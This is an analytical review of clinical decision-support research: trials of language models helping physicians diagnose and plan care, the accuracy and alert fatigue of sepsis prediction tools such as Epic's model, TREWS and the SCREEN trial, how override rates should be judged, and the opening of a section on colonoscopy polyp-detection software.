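The model working alone also benefited from a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The physicians had no training in writing prompts, and more than a quarter of them had used ChatGPT at most once. The rubric may have helped the model too, because a language model can easily fill in twelve boxes of evidence, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may write little in some of them.

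Still, the physicians had access to the same model and gained almost nothing. They may have asked narrow questions and received worse answers than the researchers did, or they may have received good answers and not used them. The scores alone don't show which happened. Goh and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that hospitals either train clinicians in prompting or build good prompts into the software.

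### Decisions about treatment and tests

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but a decision about what to do next often doesn't. Suppose a hospital patient's scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in the upper part of a lung, which may well be cancer. The best next step could be an immediate biopsy if she is unlikely to come back, a scheduled biopsy if the hospital can make sure she does, another kind of scan if she doesn't want an invasive procedure, or repeat imaging if she doesn't have long to live anyway.

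*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 92 physicians who worked through five cases. New information arrived in stages, so they had to revise their plans. GPT-4 clearly helped in this trial. Physicians who had it scored 43.0%, while those with only their usual resources scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

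In this trial, GPT-4 improved scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0) on questions about diagnosis and by 6.1 points on questions about management. Other differences between the trials therefore seem more likely to explain their results than whether the questions were about diagnosis or management. Physicians without the model earned only about a third of the points here, against three quarters in the earlier trial, so they had more room to improve. Physicians in this trial also completed more cases (375 against 244), which narrows the interval. Those with GPT-4 spent two minutes longer on each case, whereas in the earlier trial they were, if anything, slightly faster. The two results are also fairly close, since the earlier trial was compatible with a gain of up to 8 points, though the two scales aren't equivalent.

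The rubric in the management trial gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduces the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). Whether this adjustment is fair depends on what the extra text contains, since considering the patient's wishes improves a plan but ordering every available test may make it worse. The researchers capped the points for each question, which limits the reward for padding. They also had the answers rated for harm, and found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. Using the model seems to have added good ideas without much changing the number of dangerous ones.

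GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The model gave only 25 answers, so the estimate of that difference is imprecise, with an interval from about −7 to 9 points. The model scored 7.3 points higher than the physicians who didn't use it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either (interval −0.7 to 15.4).

### A system built for two opinions

Everett and colleagues took up the suggestion that the software should handle the prompting. They wrote a long set of instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner, and tested it with 70 physicians, using the same format, rubric and vignettes as the 2024 trial. They randomly assigned each session of up to five physicians to one of two procedures.

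In the AI-first procedure, physicians pasted the case into the system, which listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. They then wrote their own answers and could ask for a synthesis that compared the two sets of answers.

In the AI-second procedure, the physician first answered the case alone, using her usual resources. She then pasted the case and her answers into the system. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently and then produce a table showing which diagnoses came from her, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. She then kept or changed her answers. In either procedure, she could also discuss the case freely with the system.

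Physicians scored 85% on average with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. With usual resources only, the score was 75%.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, against usual resources | 9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |
| AI second, against usual resources | 6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first, against AI second | 3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 |
| AI first, against AI second, counting only final diagnosis and next steps | 8.9 | 1.1 to 16 |

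Both procedures therefore did better than usual resources. The trial didn't establish an overall difference between the two, though it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The result in the last row is statistically significant, but it comes from one of several secondary analyses and needs confirming.

The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of about 90%, based on 30 answers. The assisted physicians scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few answers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they performed as well as the AI.

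The trial had no separate group with usual resources. The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's output. The gain of 6.8 points is therefore a before-and-after difference, and some of it could come from looking at the case twice, as in mammography studies with sequential display. The gain of 9.9 points is more reliable because it compares randomly assigned groups of physicians. But the AI-second physicians knew help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers.

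The advice also made some answers worse. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of the 146 AI-second cases, though they rose in 52.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement since the 2024 trial, because unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone each scored about the same in both trials. The design may well have helped, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and physicians who pasted the full case into a standard chatbot might have gained as much. A facilitator showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, which by itself would fix the problem of narrow questions. The participants were also more used to chatbots than those in the 2024 trial. Part of the apparent improvement could also be chance, because the gain of 6.8 points lies inside the 2024 trial's confidence interval.

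### Who should answer first

People who see an estimate before making their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. This is the usual argument for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's opinion. In the second trial, however, the AI's answer moved towards the physician's when the physician answered first, a problem that had received less attention.

The researchers compared 29 encounters from each group, matched by case. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of encounters when it hadn't seen her answers, and in 48% when she had pasted them in. For next steps, the figure rose from 24% to 52%. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering her input, but her answers were already in the text it was analysing. The sample covers only two of the six vignettes, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is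 too large to dismiss.

A physician with a wrong idea could thus receive what looks like independent support for it. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the AI's errors become correlated with hers, which reduces the pair's possible gain. The data don't show how often this lowered a score, and the critique in the synthesis might still have exposed a weak diagnosis. A simple remedy would be to send the model only the case at first and the physician's answers later.

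The trial's evidence on anchoring in physicians is less clear. AI-first physicians did at least as well as AI-second ones, but this doesn't rule out a problem with anchoring, because the AI scored close to 90% on these cases and moving towards its answers was usually a good idea. If one order makes physicians follow the AI more, their results will depend more on how accurate the AI is. To find out which order is safer, researchers would have to test both with wrong advice.

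### An adviser no better than the doctor

In September 2026, news reports described a trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't make them more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) identifies the source as a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues on the ALLIANCE trial. The software, Prof. Valmed, is a language-model system that has been on sale in the European Union as a medical product since March 2025.

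The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without the software. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists and that the cases were uncommon diseases from published case reports. One was Cogan syndrome in a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the registry entry at Syfrah.

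| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after using it | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| One of three diagnoses correct | 49.2% | 39.2% (difference not significant) |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The first two rows show why a control group matters. A study with only the data in the left-hand column would have reported that the software raised accuracy by half.

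In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed by itself put the correct diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time. Physicians with ordinary reference sources did as well, so copying the software's first diagnosis every time would not have improved on their results. Physicians therefore had little to gain from the software apart from the time saved, which could still be worth having. Yesil Science takes the result as a sign that strong models fail once doctors use them, but that description better fits the 2024 trial, where GPT-4 was more than good enough to help the physicians and they failed to benefit from it.

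More worryingly, physicians' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57% with the software, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The control group was overconfident too. The preprint also reports substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance.

With only three cases, a tool that always solves one and never the other two scores 33.3%, but replacing one of the failed cases with an easier one it can solve would raise its score to 66.7%. An earlier trial by an overlapping team had a very different result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students three rheumatology vignettes, with or without ChatGPT-4o. In the published version, students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% without it, but took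 505 seconds per case, against 287. They also did better than the model alone, which is a rare example of complementarity, but this result could easily depend on which three cases the researchers chose.

### From a written case to a conversation

The writer of a vignette chooses which facts the doctor sees. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to find the facts themselves. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a virtual patient simulated by GPT-4o. The patient answered only what the doctor asked, and doctors could request a physical examination but no scans or laboratory tests.

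In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant used the conversation to display possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller model, and could draw on over 1,000 clinical guidelines. It did not have access to the written case on which the patient was based, so its suggestions depended on how well the doctor questioned the patient.

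Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the difference was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

The comparison favours the assistant because the doctors without it had no other help. They couldn't look anything up, unlike doctors in the trials that allowed usual resources. The researchers also deliberately chose 40 hard cases. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

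The trial also ran the assistant silently in consultations where doctors couldn't see its advice, so the researchers could count how often a doctor made the same mistake without being influenced by it. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the visible consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). It was wrong in 47 of the hidden ones, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). Many of the 29 matches would therefore probably have happened without the advice. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its interval (−2.7 to 36.8) includes zero, so the trial suggests over-reliance without establishing it.

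The paper also reports a gain of 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of 8 on the easiest. These figures should be treated with caution. The researchers defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it, based on an average of only three consultations per case, and then used the same consultations to measure the gain. They acknowledge this problem, which Yu and colleagues warned about in the chest X-ray data, and call the finding exploratory.

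### Diagnoses from emergency records

Real records are messier than vignettes, and a model might do worse on them. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, April 2026) tested this and also ran several experiments on prepared cases. They used o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.

The records came from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians gave second opinions based on what the record contained at three points: on arrival, at the first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors then rated the answers without knowing their source (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). In one case, the model correctly attributed a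 patient's symptoms to lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body and can inflame the heart (Michigan Public, 2026, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*).

The model did at least as well as the physicians at every stage. Its lead was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information. At that stage, according to the medical reference service epocrates, the model found the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of the 76 cases (51 patients), while the two physicians did so in 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38). With so few cases, each percentage is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the exact size of the lead is hard to know.

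These results make it unlikely that earlier high scores came only from tidy vignettes. But they show only how the model performs alone, because no physician in the emergency experiment used its answers to make a decision, and its diagnoses had no effect on the patients. Adam Rodman, a senior author, tells Narang that the study doesn't mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go before they know the diagnosis. They can also see and hear the patient, while the model had only what others had typed. The December 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, but the journal version did not.

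In a study from the same month, Arya Rao of Harvard and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 vignettes and found them accurate on the final diagnosis but poor at listing the possibilities early on (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026; Xi, *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, 2026). The emergency study, by contrast, found the model's biggest advantage over physicians at that early stage. Both findings can be true, because Rao's team scored models against a standard, while Brodeur's compared one model with physicians. Early diagnosis is hard for physicians too, so a model can be poor at it and still do better than a physician with the same information.

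### What should carry over to stronger models

GPT-4's scores when working alone won't apply to newer models. They were already near the top of the scale in the diagnostic trials, so those six cases couldn't show much improvement from a better model. The finding that access to a chatbot doesn't help physicians is also weak evidence about the present, because the participants were new to the tool and the confidence interval included some benefit.

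Findings about the physicians seem more likely to hold as models improve, since a stronger model would not obviously stop them from becoming overconfident. The AI's tendency to repeat a physician's diagnoses has to be measured again for each model, though leaving those diagnoses out of the first request should prevent it with any model. Vignettes also remain limited, because even a stronger model that reads a finished summary depends on whoever examined the patient and decided what to write down.

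Some newer studies use stronger models but do not test whether physicians do better with them. In the trial of warnings described earlier, for example, every group had ChatGPT-5.1. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* compares three tools without physicians using them.

Qualified physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the trials described here, and doing so will become harder as models improve. The earlier formula shows why. Suppose a physician is right in 75% of cases, a model is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. If she accepts half of the advice that contradicts her, she will be right in 82.5% of cases. With a model that is right in 97%, she would reach 86%. But when she is wrong and the model is right, she would have to accept its advice more than two thirds of the time to outperform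 the first model and about 91% of the time to outperform the second, even if she never accepted wrong advice.

This strengthens the case for letting a model answer some questions alone, as long as the questions resemble those in these trials, with the facts already collected and written down. The case is weaker in a consultation, where the assistant in Madrid had only the doctor's questions to work with and its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 conversations.

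## Sepsis alerts: what happens when clinicians ignore or override a warning

Physicians in the vignette trials had set time aside for each case and could consult the software when they liked, but a sepsis alert appears without being requested, often while the nurse or doctor is busy with someone else. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, affects about 1.7 million American adults each year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its common signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other conditions.

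Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evidence that patients who get them promptly are less likely to die. There isn't much time, because in the four American health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the typical patient with sepsis met the criteria for it between four and nine hours after arriving. An alert can help only if a clinician sees it, believes it enough to examine the patient, and starts treatment sooner than she would have without it.

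### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model uses the data in each patient's record to recalculate a risk score every 15 to 20 minutes, and it can alert staff when the score passes a cut-off.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, who also led the 2026 study, and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. With a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It flagged only 7% of the patients with sepsis before anyone else had acted in time, meaning that they were flagged and hadn't received timely antibiotics. These percentages imply roughly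 the following numbers:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,900 |
| With an alert and sepsis | 840 |
| With an alert and sepsis, but without timely antibiotics | 180 |

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, which matches the 12% positive predictive value in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But nearly four in five of the flagged patients with sepsis got antibiotics in time anyway, so staff would have had to assess almost 40 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis and didn't get antibiotics in time.

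Those numbers assume that staff respond only to the first alert for each patient. If they re-examined patients every time the score passed the cut-off, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to make 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. (The same article gives 15 instead of eight for the first-alert figure, which doesn't fit a positive predictive value of 12%.)

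Epic objected that the Michigan team had set the cut-off too low, and pointed to a South Carolina study that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at the team's cut-off. It couldn't have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all cut-offs.

Epic itself had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap mostly to how Epic defined sepsis when it built the model. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition by detecting signs that doctors are already worried. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

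Later work supports Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a study in which the model couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's accuracy was 87% overall, 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only the data from before they ordered a blood culture. A doctor who has ordered a culture is already considering infection and doesn't need an alert to suggest it.

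### Alert fatigue and the second version

Staff who receive many false or unhelpful warnings begin to pay less attention to all of them, which researchers call alert fatigue. The commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Ignoring such alerts isn't necessarily careless, because other patients have to wait while staff assess each one. If each assessment took ten minutes, staff using the model as it performed in Michigan would spend about 80 minutes to find one patient with sepsis and more than six hours to find one who wouldn't otherwise have had timely antibiotics.

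Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. All four health systems in the 2026 study did so. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital encounters and set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
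| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version did better than the first at every site. Its AUCs remained fairly high, between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation). But a nurse would notice less improvement than the AUCs suggest. At MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, four in five flagged patients didn't have sepsis, because so few patients there did. Oregon's AUC was lower, but its alerts were more often right because sepsis was over three times as common there.

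Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for a set period after the first, such as eight hours. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more likely to be right. The figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, since the model has no reliable score for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

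As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model, and asked clinicians to enter a response to each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals, where it produced 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

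Clinicians were much more attentive to TREWS than staff elsewhere were to Epic's model, probably in part because more of its alerts were right. After feedback from clinicians, the developers also made the system at one hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which probably delayed some alerts but spared staff many weak ones. According to the commentary on algorithms that fail patients, much of the credit belongs to nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, though the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

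The best-known result comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as evidence that an alert can improve patients' outcomes.

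That conclusion goes too far. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so at best it measures the benefit of responding quickly to one. It may not even measure that, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and they probably did so most often when the sepsis was easy to recognise. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 600 of 1,000 flagged patients have textbook sepsis and 12% of them die, while the other 400 have a confusing mixture of symptoms and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 40% in the second, and prompt confirmation doesn't affect anyone's survival.

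- The promptly confirmed alerts belong to 480 textbook patients and 160 confusing ones. About 90 of these 640 patients die, or 14.0%.
- The others belong to 120 textbook patients and 240 confusing ones. About 62 of these 360 patients die, or 17.3%.

The difference is 3.3 points, although neither the alert nor the response to it had any effect. Adams said in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team had tried to control for as many other factors as possible. But a hospital record doesn't fully capture how confusing a patient looked at the bedside. Freethink also notes that late confirmation may signal an overwhelmed care team, which could harm a patient with or without an alert.

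The bias could also run the other way. The sickest patients are often the easiest to recognise, and if clinicians confirmed their alerts first, the real benefit of a quick response would be larger than 3.3 points. The comparison can't settle this. (Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS, also founded Bayesian Health, the company behind it, as Scientific American reports, which is another reason to want an independent trial.)

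### Running the tool silently

In a silent evaluation, the tool runs on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Researchers can then measure how many alerts staff would have received, how many would have been right, and how long before the first antibiotic order each would have appeared. Live data matters because some test results reach the record hours late, a delay that a stored dataset can easily hide.

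Running the tool silently also keeps its alerts from affecting its measured accuracy. The 2026 study's criteria for sepsis required a clinician to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a visible alert prompts those orders, a doubtful case can be counted as sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. An alert could also be counted as a false alarm if it led to early antibiotics that kept the patient from getting sick enough to meet the criteria. At the four sites, staff saw alerts from the second version while the first ran silently, so the comparison wasn't quite even. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch.

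A silent evaluation can't show whether staff would notice an alert, believe it or get tired of it, or whether patients would do better. If the tool would have warned staff four hours before they ordered antibiotics, it could have saved at most four hours, and none if everyone ignored it. Silent running is more informative when a trial compares it with visible alerts. The consultation experiment in Madrid did this with simulated patients.

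### SCREEN, a randomised trial of a simple rule

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which tested sepsis alerts on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software, which was not a machine-learning model, raised an alert when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

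SCREEN was a cluster-randomised trial with a stepped-wedge design. The researchers randomised whole wards instead of individual patients. All the wards began with silent alerts, then switched to visible ones in random order, five wards every two or three months, until every ward had them. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the new system. Its weakness is that patients with visible alerts come later in the trial, on average, than patients without, so anything else that changes over the same months can distort the comparison.

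The Covid-19 pandemic arrived during the study. According to the summary at Critical Care Reviews, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid on admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent ones. The raw death rates were almost the same, 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment for the period and for differences between wards, the risk of death with visible alerts was 0.85 times the risk with silent ones (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

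The adjustment was planned in advance, and a stepped-wedge trial needs one. But the whole benefit depends on it, and hospitals were changing from month to month at the time. Differences in care are one check on whether the result is plausible. Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered a visible one. Of these patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with silent alerts, and 80.8% received new antibiotics during their stay on the ward, compared with 72.2%.

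The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 140 fewer deaths. The differences in treatment amount to roughly 330 more patients receiving early fluids and 370 more receiving new antibiotics. The alerts would have had to prevent one death for every two or three patients whose treatment changed, which seems like a lot. This suggests that the true benefit is smaller than 15%, but it doesn't refute the result, because nurses may also have watched flagged patients more closely and the treatment figures are unadjusted.

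There were signs of harm too. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. But they were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure. If the mortality result is right, even a crude rule can help when the hospital links it to clear instructions about what to do next. That result doesn't show whether a machine-learning model would do better.

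### Randomised trials of machine-learning alerts

Most research on machine-learning alerts doesn't test them in patient care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies had looked at what happened once staff used the alerts.

One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of the 256 sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the 318 in the control group. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The model was very accurate (its AUC was 0.93), but the clinicians were already fast, so there was little time to save.

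The same review describes a randomised project with 598 emergency patients in which the software put a sepsis flag in the patient's record and also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. These gains are larger, perhaps because treatment started later in the control group, or because the pharmacist could notice an alert that others had missed. No group had only the flag, so the results don't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

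*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) used the stepped-wedge design in four children's emergency departments to test whether a machine-learning tool would lead staff to treat more children before septic shock began. That outcome is closer to a patient's interests than an AUC, but it still measures treatment rather than patients' health. In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. As with TREWS, this association doesn't show how much of the difference the alerts caused.

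### When an override is the right decision

An override rate alone is little evidence of how well clinicians respond to alerts, though hospitals often track it and treat a high rate as a problem. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 alerts, of which 12 are correct, as in the Michigan study, and each overrides 88. One could have overridden only the false alerts, while the other overrode all 12 correct alerts and 76 false ones.

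| | False alerts overridden (of 88) | Correct alerts overridden (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who judges every alert correctly | 88 | 0 |
| Clinician who overrides at random | 77 | 11 |

Two groups of clinicians could both override 88% of sepsis alerts, with one group making no mistakes and the other missing nearly every patient with sepsis. To tell them apart, someone has to review the individual decisions. Researchers have long done this for medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about allergies, high doses or drugs that interact. Pharmacists or physicians read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. A doctor who overrides an allergy warning for a drug that the patient has safely taken for years makes a good decision, even though the software applied its rule correctly.

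Reviewers have to judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time. Reviewers who know that a patient later died of sepsis tend to think the override was a mistake, even if the signs were faint. Having two reviewers work separately also helps, since their disagreements give some idea of how debatable the cases are.

Overriding a correct sepsis alert can be appropriate. In the Michigan study, about 660 of the 840 correct alerts concerned patients who got antibiotics in time anyway, and a doctor who had already started treatment would lose nothing by dismissing the alert. Accepted alerts need review too, because a clinician who confirms a false one may give a patient unnecessary antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed 38% of TREWS alerts, but this can't be taken as the share that were correct because it is based on the clinicians' own judgements.

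Alerts that nobody opened don't belong in the override rate. A hospital can deal with unseen alerts by sending them to someone else or at a better time, but if clinicians read the alerts and rightly reject them, the hospital needs a more accurate tool. The same distinction applies to warnings from a language model, such as those in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

### Measuring more than agreement

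Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to judging decision support mainly by whether clinicians accept its advice. They group the usual measures (trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task) under the acronym TRAP. Their position paper makes four complaints about studies that use these measures:

- Accepting or rejecting advice isn't a yes-or-no matter. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, intensive care clinicians followed parts of a recommendation and left others.
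- An experiment may give the AI a role that it won't have in practice. Advice that looks useful in a study is superfluous if it appears after the doctor has already placed the order.
- The AI's task is often only part of what the clinician is trying to do. Even a wrong diagnosis might prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that the designers didn't plan, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

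A nurse may decide that a flagged patient doesn't have sepsis but check his blood pressure every hour from then on. The nurse has rejected the alert's advice, but the extra checks may still have made the patient safer. Epic's first sepsis model often warned about patients whose doctors were already treating them. A study that counted how often clinicians agreed with the alerts would have scored those cases as successes.

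Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then observe it in conditions as close as possible to real work. Radiologists, for example, could write a free-text report as they would for a patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. Other studies could measure how well clinicians complete the later steps of a patient's care, or simulate conversations between doctors and patients or within a care team. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against assuming that results for an AI in one role, such as giving second opinions, apply to an AI in another, such as sending alerts.

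Their argument is persuasive for tools that do more than give an answer, but weaker as a defence of wrong advice. In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis scored worse. Some might have corrected the mistake with a later test, but nobody has shown that they would. Extra tests and treatment can also harm patients, as the additional *C. difficile* infections in SCREEN suggest. Kshatri proposes judging sepsis alerts by whether they speed up recognition and appropriate treatment without too many alerts or more overtreatment. Those measures would credit an alert for prompting a useful check on a patient who turned out not to have sepsis, but would also count any antibiotics the patient didn't need.

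## Colonoscopy: detection trials, routine practice and loss of skill

Colonoscopy software shows its advice on the screen the doctor is already watching, whereas sepsis alerts interrupt clinicians who are often busy with something else. The doctor, an endoscopist, guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The software analyses the live video and outlines anything that may be a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The endoscopist decides whether each outlined area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

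### Counting adenomas instead of cancers

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps called adenomas, and removing them prevents cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Researchers use this rate because few patients develop cancer after a colonoscopy and those cancers can take years to appear, so a trial that counted cancers would have to be very large and long.

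Patients whose endoscopists have high detection rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes Dutch data in which this protection lasted ten years. Nanette van Roermund, who presented the data, takes this to mean that even cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from missed polyps.

That evidence compares endoscopists with one another, and it may not apply to a detection rate that software has raised. Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that a high rate probably reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. An endoscopist who looks behind every fold will also find more of the dangerous growths. Software can mark only what the camera shows. It could raise her detection rate by pointing out tiny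 adenomas in plain view, without making her inspection more thorough. The extra detections might then prevent few cancers.

### What the trials found

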